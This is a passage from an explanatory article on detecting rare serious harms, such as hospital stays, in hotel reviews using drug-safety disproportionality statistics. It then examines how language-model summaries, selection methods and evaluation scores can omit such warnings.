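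The *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM) takes the amount of shrinkage from the data instead of fixing it at 0.5. In the simple version used by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS*, the analyst describes how the true ratios vary with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. If its parameters are α and β, then after *a* reports, the average estimate of the true ratio is

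(*a* + α) / (*E* + β).

The EBGM is the geometric mean of the possible values of the true ratio, which is slightly lower than their arithmetic mean. Analysts usually require EB05, the value that the true ratio exceeds with 95 per cent probability, to be at least 2.

If α and β are both 0.5, the average is the same ratio used in the IC, and the invented hotel has an EBGM of 4.9 and an EB05 of 2.2. A real system would estimate α and β from all its hotels. If nearly all of them had ratios close to 1, the curve would be narrow and the shrinkage would be stronger.

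The table shows how the results change with the number of hospital reports for a hotel with 1,000 reviews. The EB05 column uses 0.5 for both parameters. Results in bold pass the usual threshold.

| Hospital reports | ROR (95% interval) | IC (IC025) | EB05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 (0.3 to 14.4) | 0.6 (−3.2) | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4.0 (0.99 to 16.3) | 1.3 (−1.3) | 0.6 |
| 3 | **6.0 (1.9 to 19.0)** | 1.8 (−0.3) | 1.1 |
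| 4 | **8.0 (2.9 to 21.9)** | **2.1 (0.4)** | 1.6 |
| 5 | **10.0 (4.1 to 24.7)** | **2.4 (0.9)** | **2.2** |

The odds ratio raises a flag at the third report, the IC at the fourth and the EBGM at the fifth. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* notes that the values of these measures aren't directly comparable, so an IC of 2.4 isn't weaker evidence than an odds ratio of 10. According to the European Medicines Agency, the choice of thresholds affects the results much more than the choice of measure, and the different measures can perform about equally well with suitable thresholds.

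### Why the first warning needs another rule

With a single hospital report, the interval runs from 0.3 to 14.4, so the hotel could be much safer than average or far more dangerous. More background data wouldn't help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the count of one.

A single report of a much rarer hazard can look stronger. Suppose one guest reports carbon monoxide poisoning, and only two of the 200,000 reviews of other hotels do. The odds ratio is 100, and the lower end of its interval is 9. The hotel still isn't flagged, because a flag requires at least three reports. Even if the hazard were equally rare everywhere, a site with 10,000 hotels of this size would have about 100 with such a report. All of them would have very high ratios and could be flagged if there were no minimum.

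The IC's lower bound can rise above zero only with at least three reports. However rare an event is, the expected count can't fall below zero, so the IC for one report can't exceed log₂(1.5/0.5), or about 1.6, and its lower bound can't exceed about −2.2. With two reports, the lower bound is at most −0.3. Changing the comparison group doesn't remove this three-report minimum.

If one in ten guests who go to hospital writes a review, about 30 will have gone by the time the third report appears. Someone therefore needs to examine every grade A report regardless of the statistics, as with designated medical events in drug safety. The ratio can then help that person decide how urgent the report is.

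### How often the flags are right

Even with a minimum of three reports, some flags will be coincidences. If the ordinary rate is 1 hospital stay per 2,000 reviews, a hotel with 1,000 reviews has about a 1.4 per cent chance of getting three or more reports by coincidence. A site with 10,000 such hotels would wrongly flag about 140 of them. Only about two of the 10,000 would get five or more reports by chance, so the invented hotel's result is much harder to dismiss.

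Raising the minimum number of reports reduces the workload but misses some real harms. In *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*, Candore, Monzon and colleagues tested odds-ratio rules against a reference list of 37,154 known drug reactions. A minimum of three reports produced 46,309 flags, of which 4,577 (9.9 per cent) matched a known reaction. A minimum of five produced 30,483, of which 4,143 (13.6 per cent) matched. The higher minimum removed about a third of the flags and lost about a tenth of the correct ones.

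Both rules found only about an eighth of the known reactions, mainly because fewer than a fifth of those reactions had any reports in EudraVigilance. Some of the flags that Candore and colleagues counted as false could be real reactions missing from the reference list.

In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used a more balanced test, with 165 true and 234 false pairs of a drug and a reaction. In their main analysis, the odds ratio missed 36 per cent of the true pairs and flagged 7 per cent of the false ones. They repeated the analysis in six other ways, for example with only American reports or only serious cases. About 60 per cent of the pairs were flagged in some analyses but not in others.

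This variation helped distinguish true pairs from false ones. True pairs were flagged in a median of five of the seven analyses, and false pairs in a median of zero. A developer could do the same by comparing a hotel with several groups and over several periods, and treating a harm that stands out in most of the comparisons as a stronger lead. The developer should choose the comparisons in advance, because anyone who picks one afterwards can usually find one that gives the answer they want.

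Regulators' staff still examine the flags before acting on them. In 2025, the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, about two thirds of them from screening EudraVigilance and most of the rest from the scientific literature. It closed 894 (74 per cent) without further action and passed 33 to its safety committee. Most of the others were still under review or monitoring at the end of the year.

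### Choosing the hotels to compare with

The invented hotel has an odds ratio of 10 against hotels in general. Suppose it is an all-inclusive beach resort, and that 80 of 20,000 reviews of similar resorts in the region report a hospital stay. The background rate is then 0.4 per cent, and the odds ratio falls to about 1.3, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.1. The hotel no longer stands out from similar resorts nearby, but a traveller who hasn't chosen a destination yet would want to know that reports of hospital stays are more common across the whole region's resorts than at hotels in general.

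Drug researchers can lose a signal in the same way. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. It has unusually many reports of heart problems compared with all other medicines, but the signal can disappear when it is compared only with other cancer drugs, because many of them also damage the heart. They recommend starting with the full database and then checking against narrower groups. In Khouri and colleagues' test, comparing drugs only with others of the same therapeutic class raised the share of true reactions missed from 36 to 52 per cent and the share of wrongly flagged pairs from 7 to 17 per cent.

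The European guideline reports that separate analyses by age group or region improved sensitivity and precision in large international databases, though small databases may have too few reports for this. A hotel site could similarly look separately at reviews from families with small children, for whom food poisoning is more dangerous.

One very bad hotel can also raise the background rate enough to hide a warning about another. If another resort in the comparison group has an outbreak that adds 400 hospital reports without changing the total number of reviews, the background rate rises from 0.05 to 0.25 per cent. The invented hotel's ratio falls from 10 to 2 and the interval now includes 1, so the hotel is no longer flagged. Drug researchers call this *masking*, and they test for it by leaving out the dominant product and repeating the calculation.

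### Adding the quality of the reports

Disproportionality gives five detailed accounts from unrelated guests the same weight as five reviews that say only "ended up in hospital". The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which analyses the World Health Organization's global database of drug reports, uses a score called vigiRank that accounts for such differences. The score combines disproportionality with how complete and recent the reports are, how many countries they come from and whether they include a written account of the case (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017, *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*).

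Their fictional example has eight reports on one drug and reaction. Three are nearly complete, three arrived in the last three years and three include a written account. The reaction is disproportionately common, and four countries each have more reports than expected. vigiRank transforms these figures, multiplies them by weights estimated from past data and adds the results to a starting value of −3.45. The total is −1.45, which corresponds to a probability of

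1 / (1 + e^1.45) ≈ 0.19.

A pair with disproportionality and none of the other evidence scores 0.023, and the highest possible score is 0.34.

In May 2014, staff at the centre used vigiRank to decide which pairs to examine first. Caster and colleagues compared the results with those from 2009 to 2013, when the centre used disproportionality alone:

| | vigiRank | Disproportionality alone |
|---|---|---|
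| Initial assessments | 194 | 1,592 |
| In-depth assessments | 18 (9%) | 215 (14%) |
| Confirmed signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |

An initial assessment was about 2.6 times as likely to lead to a signal with vigiRank as with the older filter. The difference is statistically significant, but with only six signals, the true rate for vigiRank could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 per cent. The centre had also changed its staff and working methods in the meantime. Part of the gain may come from reading the best candidates first, because staff worked down from the highest vigiRank scores, whereas the older filter passed on every pair that crossed a threshold for the first time.

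A hotel version would need different variables. Completeness could mean that a review gives the dates, the symptoms, the meal and the treatment. Nearly every review has a written account, so checking for one would add little. The number of countries matters because independent reports are stronger evidence than repeated ones. For a single hotel, the number of separate travelling parties would be a better measure of independence. The developer would also have to estimate new weights from past cases in which inspectors had confirmed or ruled out a hazard, and most review sites probably have few of these.

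vigiRank wouldn't have protected a first warning in this test either, because the centre considered only pairs with reports from at least two countries.

### What changes when the reports are reviews

*Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports* applies disproportionality to complaints about cosmetics rather than medicines, then checks whether the reports behind five selected signals come mainly from a few products and when reporting peaked. The same checks would be useful for hotels, since five hospital stays in one week suggest an outbreak, while five spread over a year could have unrelated causes.

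But cosmetics complaints still go to a regulator that sorts them using a standard medical vocabulary called MedDRA. Hotel reviews have no such vocabulary, and the ratio depends heavily on how the developer groups them. If the five hospital reports are split into two cases of food poisoning, one of salmonella, one of dehydration and one of kidney failure, no group reaches three. If the developer instead combines all stomach complaints, there might be 25 at this hotel and 4,000 at the others, for a ratio of only 1.25. Hotel sites could borrow a test from the European Medicines Agency, which suggests treating two terms as synonyms if an ordinary reporter couldn't be sure which one to use without a specialist's opinion.

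Errors in finding the reports also affect the ratio. The classifier in the earlier example found 90 per cent of the real reports and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless reviews. It would flag about 14 reviews of the invented hotel and 2,089 of the others, and the ratio would drop from 10 to 1.4 because most of the flagged reviews in both groups would be false alarms. The developer has to remove the false alarms from both groups before comparing them. Removing them only from the invented hotel's reviews would make it look safer than it is, because false alarms would still inflate the background rate.

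Duplicates have the opposite effect. If the five reviews describe only three cases, the odds ratio falls from 10.0 to 6.0 and the IC no longer raises a flag. In 2025, the European Medicines Agency assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in EudraVigilance.

Drug companies have a legal duty to pass on the serious cases they learn about, but a hotel doesn't have to post its guests' illnesses on a review site. It can even reduce its ratio without making anyone safer. If it persuades 1,000 satisfied guests to write reviews, the share of reviews reporting a hospital stay drops from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent and the ratio falls to 5. A competitor can raise the ratio by posting fake reports. Three could be enough for a flag, so a site that published a warning automatically at the third report would make such attacks easy. The FDA warns that the information in its drug reports is unverified too,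 but the commercial reward for faking a review is more direct.

Publicity can also raise the number of reports without any change in the harm. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn, reports of muscle damage increased for other drugs in its class. The Which? investigation and the group legal action could similarly prompt guests who had been ill at the Riu Palace to write reviews they would not otherwise have written. These reviews may well be true, but they exaggerate the difference between the Riu Palace and hotels that had no publicity. A developer can repeat the calculation using only reviews from before the publicity. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend this kind of before-and-after check, though they note that recent studies have found that publicity affects signal detection less than researchers once thought.

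### Why a high ratio doesn't show cause

The invented hotel's ratio of 10 doesn't mean that its guests are ten times as likely to go to hospital. Suppose its sick guests are five times as likely to write a review as sick guests elsewhere, perhaps because the manager was rude to them. The risk of going to hospital would then be only about twice as high. Comparisons of disproportionality with relative risks from proper studies of patients have found only weak to moderate correlations, and Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these measures to rank drugs by safety. Ranking hotels by their ratios would be just as misleading.

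The hotel may also attract guests who were already at higher risk. People with diabetes are more likely than others to develop pancreatitis, so diabetes drugs can have many reports of pancreatitis even if they don't cause it. Similarly, a resort with many guests over 80 will have more hospital stays than a hostel with the same kitchen. Some guests may have caught the infection on the flight or at a restaurant in town.

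Researchers often forget these limits. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 published disproportionality studies, many of which overstated the evidence for a causal link or drew clinical advice from it. Some journals have stopped accepting papers that rely on drug safety databases after a surge in submissions, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's podcast *Drug Safety Matters*. A low ratio doesn't prove safety either, since it can result from masking or from sick guests who never wrote a review.

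Regulators look for a cause by reading the individual cases and checking whether the timing, symptoms and medical histories fit together. For the five hospital stays, a reviewer would compare the dates, the meals and any diagnoses. If all five guests ate at Tuesday's buffet and fell ill by Thursday, the kitchen is the obvious place to inspect. If they had all been on the same boat trip, the lunch on board may have made them ill, and the hotel's ratio would be high because it sold them the tickets.

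## Writing the summary so that the warning stays in

Suppose a person has read the five hospital reports and decided that travellers should know about them. The warning still has to be included in a summary of about 60 words that would otherwise mostly describe the beach, the breakfast and the noise. To help keep it in, a developer can change the instruction, the material the model writes from or the layout of the page.

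### Telling the model to mention serious harm

The easiest change is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "If any review reports a death, a hospital stay, a lasting injury or an assault, mention it and give the number of reviews, even if there is only one." This is much clearer than asking for balance, which a model can provide by mentioning a minor complaint such as noise.

But the model may not follow the instruction, especially if it must also cover common themes and keep the text short. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt instructing models to reflect the full range of opinions in film reviews and omit no significant aspect. On a ten-point scale for covering the important opinions, GPT-5 scored 7.03 and the very small Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.45. In one example, two small Llama models produced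 programming instructions instead of a summary. The prompt didn't mention serious harm, so these scores only show how much the effect of a general instruction depends on the model.

### Writing from a list of claims

A more dependable method is to first extract the claims from each review as graded notes, with a supporting quote, a date and a link. A program then lists every approved grade A report as something the summary must include, and the writing model works from that list instead of the reviews. People can inspect the list to check what will be kept, which they couldn't do if the model decided while writing.

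The severe reports should go on the list before any grouping into themes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 467 comments from doctors about software that writes up their consultations. A program that grouped the comments by topic left out 148 as "noise", although they clearly contained safety concerns. The researchers then removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and grouped the rest again, which separated the types of error more clearly. One of the new groups, with 67 comments about sleep medicine, appeared to reflect a single specialist who had sent in a lot of feedback, so the list also needs to record who made each report.

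### Merging opinions before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues went further and used a program to settle disagreements between critics before a language model wrote the summary. They tested this on 914 films with an average of 94 short reviews each. First, a language model labeled each critic's opinion of seven aspects of the film, such as the plot and the performances. The program then looked for the overall verdict that disagreed least with the critics. Finally, a language model turned each part of the verdict into a sentence and combined the sentences into a paragraph.

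A verdict *w* gives each aspect *j* a 1 (good) or a 0 (bad), and each critic *c* has a score *c*ⱼ between 0 and 1. The total disagreement is

*D*(*w*) = Σ over critics Σ over aspects |*w*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ|,

and the program picks the verdict with the smallest total. It ignores any aspect that a critic didn't mention.

This helped the weak models a lot. The coverage score rose from 1.45 to 6.89 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 3.84 to 7.21 for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the gain may come from these models no longer having to process 94 reviews. GPT-5's coverage barely changed, and its score for showing where critics disagreed fell from 6.66 to 5.13.

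The formula adds up each aspect separately, so the smallest total always comes from choosing the majority verdict on each one, even though the researchers present their method as an alternative to majority voting. If the invented hotel has an aspect called "food", a good verdict contradicts the 5 hospital reports and a bad verdict contradicts the 300 reviews that praise the breakfast. The program therefore chooses "good", and the writing model receives no information about the hospital stays.

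Making "food safety" a separate aspect would help, because the program counts only the guests who mention it. The five reports would then make the verdict "bad", unless six other guests had written that the kitchen looked clean. The general method also allows rules that every verdict must obey, although the film test used none and allowed all 128 possible verdicts. A developer could add a rule that food safety can't count as good while an approved grade A report exists. Even then, a verdict of "bad" wouldn't mention the hospital or the number of reports, so the writing model would also need the list of claims.

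### Selecting for diversity

Another approach is to select claims that differ from one another. In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model split news articles into short key points. They then selected some of the points with a *determinantal point process* (DPP), a statistical model that favours varied sets, and had the language model rewrite them as a summary.

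The DPP starts from a table of similarities between all the points. Its probability of selecting a set is proportional to the determinant of that set's part of the table. For two points with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². If two notes praising the beach have a similarity of 0.9, their determinant is 0.19. If a beach note and a hospital note have a similarity of 0.1, their determinant is 0.99, so the DPP is about five times as likely to select the second pair. Once the set contains one beach note, the hundreds of others add very little.

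Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on DiverseSumm, the collection of news stories with ten articles each. The table shows the percentage of questions that a reader could answer correctly from the summaries:

| Model that writes | Single prompt | GPT-4o selects the points | DPP selects the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33 | 44 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 57 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48 | 54 | 59 |
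| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 34 | 37 |

The DPP did best with every model, though GPT-4o gained only 3 points over a single prompt. With additional questions, each based on a single article, GPT-4o's gain was 7 points. All four models are now old. The summaries were also much longer than a hotel summary, averaging from about 290 to more than 900 words.

The method has other weaknesses in handling severe warnings. A note about peacocks in the garden is as unusual as one about a hospital stay, so the DPP may select either. The five hospital reports also resemble each other, so the DPP will tend to keep only one, and the writing model will receive it as an isolated complaint. Because the DPP selects at random, the warning can appear in one month's summary and be missing from the next.

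A second experiment suggests a partial remedy. The researchers scored each point's relevance to what the reader wanted to know, and multiplied each similarity in the table by the scores of the two points. This multiplies a set's determinant by the square of each of its points' scores. With GPT-4o, the share of relevant questions answered rose from 66 to 70 per cent. A developer could score severity instead of relevance. If the hospital note scored 3 and everything else scored 1, the determinant of each set containing the note would be multiplied by 9, and the other determinants would stay the same. This would make the warning more likely to appear, but wouldn't guarantee it. If the warning has to appear, the developer should put it in the set first and let the DPP choose the rest.

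### Asking for counts first

Psychologists have found that people reason better about "5 out of 1,000" than about abstract probabilities. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested in *REFER* whether counting also helps language models. They had the model count the positive and negative reviews, then write a summary that reflected those numbers. They tried this alone and with other instructions, such as "be fair with your output" or a request to think step by step. The models summarized sets of 8 Amazon reviews or 30 political tweets, with opinions split evenly or 75 to 25.

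On the review sets that were three-quarters positive, the counting instruction alone made all five models' summaries slightly less fair, measured by how unevenly they represented positive and negative reviews. Adding it to the step-by-step request reduced the unevenness by 6 to 9 per cent for four models but increased it by 5 per cent for the smallest, Llama 3 8B. In one example, that model skipped the counting and started with "mixed reviews".

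Summaries were fairest when the researchers put the correct counts in the prompt. Developers can do the same if they already have a list of claims, because an ordinary program can count the five hospital reports and add the number to the prompt.

The rarest opinions in these tests made up 25 per cent of the input, 50 times the hospital reports' share of 0.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues also define a fair summary as one that gives each opinion the same share it has in the sources. By that definition, a fair 60-word summary of the invented hotel's reviews would include 0.3 words about the hospital reports.

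### When a closer match removes the warning

The same problem arises when a system selects reviews to match the overall distribution of opinion. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method from Amazon. The method labels each review on a seven-step scale from −30 (very negative) to +30 (very positive), then picks a small set with nearly the same mix as the whole collection. It measures the mismatch with the *Wasserstein distance*, which depends on what share of the reviews is at the wrong step and how far they are from the right one. On Yelp hotel reviews, the average mismatch was 13.6 with an ordinary search and 2.8 with one version of WARP.

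Suppose the five hospital reviews at the invented hotel are all at −30 and the other 995 are at +20. If a share *q* of the selected reviews are hospital reviews, the mismatch is

50 × |*q* − 0.005|.

A selection of 20 reviews without a hospital report has a mismatch of 0.25. Replacing one of them with a hospital report raises *q* to 0.05 and the mismatch to 2.25, nine times as high, so the method leaves the warning out. In general, if a share *p* of all reviews contains a warning, including one warning improves the match only when the selection has more than 1/(2*p*) reviews, which is 100 for the hospital stays.

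Thakur and colleagues were concerned with complaints more common than a rare warning. Their example is a hotel where 40 per cent of guests complain about noise, and they tested WARP only on subjects where minority sentiment made up at least 10 per cent. Matching proportions works well in such cases. WARP beat a DPP by 8 percentage points when a panel of language models judged how accurately the answers reflected the frequency of each view. The two were about equal when the panel judged only whether the answers mentioned every viewpoint, which is the more useful standard for a rare warning.

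A developer can give WARP a different target, such as 5 per cent for severe warnings, which would reserve one place in 20 for them. The developer would also have to label reviews by severity, because the guest who gave four stars and mentioned that her son was on a drip would probably fall on the positive side of the scale. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, whose method also selects a balanced subset of reviews, leaves to future work a version that lets analysts prioritise safety issues.

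### The rules that platforms use

The companies' rules have the same weakness, because each depends on frequency or volume. GetYourGuide promises to include the most common criticism, which would cover a hospital stay only if that were the most frequent complaint.

Google requires a consistent theme for a summary on Maps. The beach alone meets that requirement, so the hospital stays don't affect whether the hotel gets a summary. Google also says its review summaries highlight what is common in the reviews.

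Booking.com's minimum of 15 written reviews prevents summaries based on three or four opinions, but it doesn't affect what goes into the summary of a hotel with 1,000 reviews. A small guesthouse with 14 reviews, five of them about hospital stays, would have no summary. According to PhocusWire, the company also has people adjust its algorithm when more users mark summaries as "not helpful", but a traveller who doesn't know that a summary left out hospital stays has no reason to mark it that way.

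Some companies also tailor summaries to the reader. Lighthouse, for example, shows couples a summary of reviews by other couples. Suppose 200 of the invented hotel's reviews come from families, including all five hospital reports. Those reports then make up 2.5 per cent of the reviews summarised for families and none of those summarised for couples, although both groups eat at the same buffet. Severe warnings should therefore bypass this filter too.

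### Withholding the summary

As a safeguard, Tripadvisor removes the summary after reports of serious incidents. This at least avoids false reassurance, because a traveller won't read "spotless" at the top of the page. In its reply to Which?, the company argued that removing the summary also helps make the warnings "highly visible", but that is true only if travellers then find the right reviews among 1,000.

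Travellers can't tell from a missing summary that a hotel has had a serious incident. Suppose a site has 1,000 hotels without a summary because they have too few reviews, and 50 without one because of a serious incident. Only 1 in 21 missing summaries is then due to an incident, so travellers will reasonably assume that the hotel is new or little known. Withholding the summary also removes useful information about the noise or the rooms.

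This approach also depends heavily on the classifier. The one in the earlier example wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless reviews. At a hotel with 995 harmless reviews, it would almost certainly flag at least one and remove the summary. Even if a second reader threw out 90 per cent of the false alarms, the chance of wrongly removing the summary would still be about 63 per cent. If a hotel has only one real report and the classifier misses it, the reassuring summary stays up.

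Suppressing the summary makes more sense as a temporary measure while someone examines a report. The site can replace the summary with a sentence such as "We are not showing a summary because guests have reported a serious safety incident" and a link to the reviews. Or it can withhold only the praise that conflicts with the reports. At the Riu Palace, that would have meant dropping "spotless" and keeping "lively entertainment".

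### A separate place for warnings

The warning can also have its own field on the page, so that themes such as the beach don't crowd it out. A developer can add this field without changing the summarizer. Tripadvisor has tried something similar. In late 2017, rape victims found that the site had removed their warnings for not being family-friendly. According to Fortune (2019), the company apologised and put temporary badges next to hotels where people had raised "health, discrimination and safety" issues. A badge is easier to notice than a missing summary, but a traveller who sees only the badge can't tell whether the issue was food poisoning or assault.

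Notes with specific content have shown some promise in medicine. *CARE* (2026) describes software that adds notes about possible omissions to finished medical summaries. In a preliminary study with 75 reviews by clinicians, the software raised the share of omissions covered during the review from 50 to 79 per cent without making reviews longer, but the share clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60 per cent. The clinicians were also checking summaries as part of the study, and a traveller looking for a beach will probably read less carefully.

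For the invented hotel, a smooth summary might read:

> Guests love the beachfront setting and the generous breakfast. Some mention noise at night, and a few had issues with the food.

Suppose the five families all stayed in August. A better version would be:

> About 600 of 1,000 reviews praise the beach and about 300 praise the breakfast. About 120 complain of noise at night.
>
> Reports of serious illness: In 5 of 1,000 reviews from the past 12 months, guests report that someone in their party went to hospital with food poisoning. They stayed between 3 and 24 August 2026. We have not confirmed these reports or their cause.
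>
> *Read the 5 reviews* | *Read the hotel's reply*

"Went to hospital" replaces "had issues" so that the reader knows how serious the harm was. The count and the total show that such reports are rare. The dates show that they are recent and close together, which could point to an outbreak. "Guests report" attributes the claim to the guests, whereas "guests caught food poisoning from the buffet" would state an unconfirmed claim as fact. A word like "allegedly" would suggest doubt. The text counts reviews instead of patients because two reviews might describe the same child.

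The warning takes 44 words, most of a 60-word summary, which is a good reason to give it its own field. To keep a language model from softening the warning, an ordinary program can insert the harm, the numbers, the dates and the links into a sentence that people have approved.

### Fairness to the hotel

A hotel can object that the site is publicizing unproved accusations. The praise is unproved too, since no one at the site inspects the kitchen before the summary calls it "immaculate". But a false report of food poisoning can harm a hotel far more than false praise harms a traveller, and some reports may be fake, so a person should read them before the field appears. The field should also link to the hotel's reply. For a report of assault, it can say "a member of staff" without giving a name.

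Warnings that the software attaches to the wrong business are harder to defend. In *Gemini repeatedly making mistakes with review of our Inn*, a Google forum post by lubbesuh, an innkeeper in Washington State complains that AI summaries mention blood on the sheets and dirty rooms at his inn, which has 4.7 stars on Google. He believes the complaints come from reviews of other lodgings, and writes that his wife has spent hours a day for months trying to correct the summaries. His account is unverified, but Tripadvisor's chatbot seems to have made similar mistakes. If every warning links to the reviews it is based on, an owner can show within minutes that those reviews are about another place. Google has a reasonable rule for its business summaries on Maps. It removes review snippets that belong to an unrelated place but doesn't remove a summary for being negative.

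### Readers who overreact or stop noticing

Some travellers will cancel over a very small risk. They may take "5 of 1,000 reviews" to mean that one guest in 200 ends up in hospital, although guests who fall ill may be more likely to write a review. A comparison can help, such as "Across other hotels on this site, about 1 review in 2,000 reports a hospital stay." The site should name the comparison group, because the invented hotel looks much less unusual next to similar resorts. Some people will still cancel, which may be sensible for a family with a baby, and softening the warning to prevent this would mean making the decision for them.

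Travellers may stop noticing warnings if every grade A report produces one. The warning field should therefore be absent from most pages and appear only after a person or a separate check has approved the reports. It should also expire when the reports are old, unless new ones arrive. Specific wording may also help, because travellers can act on "5 guests report hospital stays in August" but not on "safety concerns reported".

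## Choosing a score that falls when a warning is missing

A developer who changes the prompt or the model needs a number that shows whether warnings still reach the summary. Most standard scores for summaries can't provide it. Some stay the same when a warning disappears, and at least one goes up. To see why, take two summaries of the invented hotel. The first leaves out the warning:

> Guests love the beach. Guests praise the breakfast. Some guests complain about noise at night.

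The second adds a sentence:

> Five reviews report hospital stays for food poisoning.

### Word overlap

*ROUGE* compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person. One common version counts the words that the two texts share, doubles that number and divides it by the total number of words in both. Suppose the reference for the invented hotel is:

> The beach is wonderful and the breakfast is generous. Noise at night bothers some guests. Five reviews mention hospital stays after food poisoning.

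The summary without the warning shares 9 words with the reference and scores 0.47. The one with the warning shares 15 and scores 0.65. But if that summary's last sentence were "No reviews mention hospital stays after food poisoning", it would share 16 words and score 0.70, because ROUGE counts shared words regardless of what the sentence means.

The result also depends on what the reference contains. If its writer had left out the hospital stays, the summary without the warning would score 0.60 and the one with it only 0.47. This could easily happen with 1,000 reviews, because nobody can remember so much text at once, as Malon (2023) points out in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*. A commonly used set of Amazon references covers only eight reviews per product.

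In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) tested scores for chest X-ray reports on 30 cases in which three radiologists had agreed how to rank several drafts. ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of shared words, matched the radiologists' ranking in only 2 cases. The researchers' own score, also called CRIMSON, matched it in all 30, but they designed both the score and the test.

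### Entailment and atomic facts

An *entailment* score uses a model to estimate whether the sources imply each sentence of the summary, then averages the results. The hotel's reviews support every sentence in both summaries, so both should score 1.00.

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, give a financial example of the same problem. A bank reports its revenue, its interest income and $1.5 billion set aside for bad loans because of recession concerns. A summary that gives only the revenue and interest income gets a perfect score from MiniCheck, an entailment checker, even though it omits the main risk.

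Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, check smaller units. People or a program break a text into *atomic facts*, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and check them against a trusted source:

FActScore = supported atomic facts in the text / all atomic facts in the text.

Both hotel summaries score 1.00 again. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision, not recall, so a model can score higher by writing fewer facts.

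Adding the warning to a summary that already scores 1.00 can't raise its score but can lower it. Suppose the longer summary says that the hospital stays were in June, when they were in August. It has six atomic facts (the beach, the breakfast, the noise, the hospital stays, the food poisoning and the month), and the reviews support five of them. Its score drops to 0.83, although it is far more useful to a traveller than the summary that scores 1.00. A developer who chose prompts by faithfulness alone would tend to pick ones that produce summaries that avoid difficult subjects.

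Faithfulness scores measure whether the sources support each statement in the summary. If the summary omits the hospital stays, there is no statement about them to check. A score can reflect the omission only if it measures whether content from the sources, or from a reference that includes the hospital stays, appears in the summary.

### Questions and coverage

*QuestEval* (2021) describes a score that combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*). To measure precision, a program generates questions from the summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers. To measure recall, it generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary answers them. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

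Suppose the program generates four questions from the hotel's reviews, about the beach, the breakfast, the noise and the hospital stays. The shorter summary contains the answers to three, so its recall is 0.75 and its final score is 0.86. The longer summary scores 1.00.

This works only if the program generates a question about the hospital stays and gives it enough weight. According to *QFS-Composer* (2026), QuestEval weights each source question by its relevance to the text. If the hospital question had a weight of 0.1 and the other three each had a weight of 1, the shorter summary would score 0.98.

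Question answering can also work badly with opinions. Malon tested whether QAFactEval, another question-based score, could recognise when a product review supported a summary sentence. It recognised only 21.5 per cent of the pairs in which the review did. One of its questions was "What type of shoes run a bit narrow?", to which the answer is a type of shoe rather than the complaint about the fit.

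Coverage is more direct. A person or program lists the facts in the sources and counts how many appear in the summary. With the same four facts, the shorter summary scores 3/4 and the longer one 4/4.

| Score | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, reference includes the warning | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE, reference omits the warning | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Entailment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
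| FActScore | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QuestEval, equal weights | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Coverage | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The table assumes that programs make no mistakes, but deciding whether a summary contains a given fact is hard to automate. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary contained a particular fact and the other didn't. It measured the chance that a method would rate a summary with the omission as more suspicious than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.64. These methods used fairly small models, and some were the researchers' own adaptations of published ones.

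Their alternative changes the fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. In the hotel example, a tester could replace "hospital" with "pharmacy" in all five reviews. This should lower the probability of a summary that mentions the hospital but hardly affect that of one about the beach. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, but only 0.59 to 0.62 after the researchers corrected for the effect of rewording a fact without changing its meaning. A tester also has to choose in advance which facts to check.

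### Opinion prevalence

Malon proposed a score specifically for review summaries. For each sentence in the summary, a program counts the reviews that support it and divides by the total number of reviews. The *opinion prevalence* of the summary is the average over its sentences:

prevalence = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / (*n* × *m*),

where *n* is the number of sentences, *m* is the number of reviews and *s*ₖ is the number of reviews that support sentence *k*. A sentence counts as zero if an earlier one already implies it, or if it follows trivially from having bought the product. This prevents a summary from scoring well by repeating its most popular point or stating that a shoe is a shoe.

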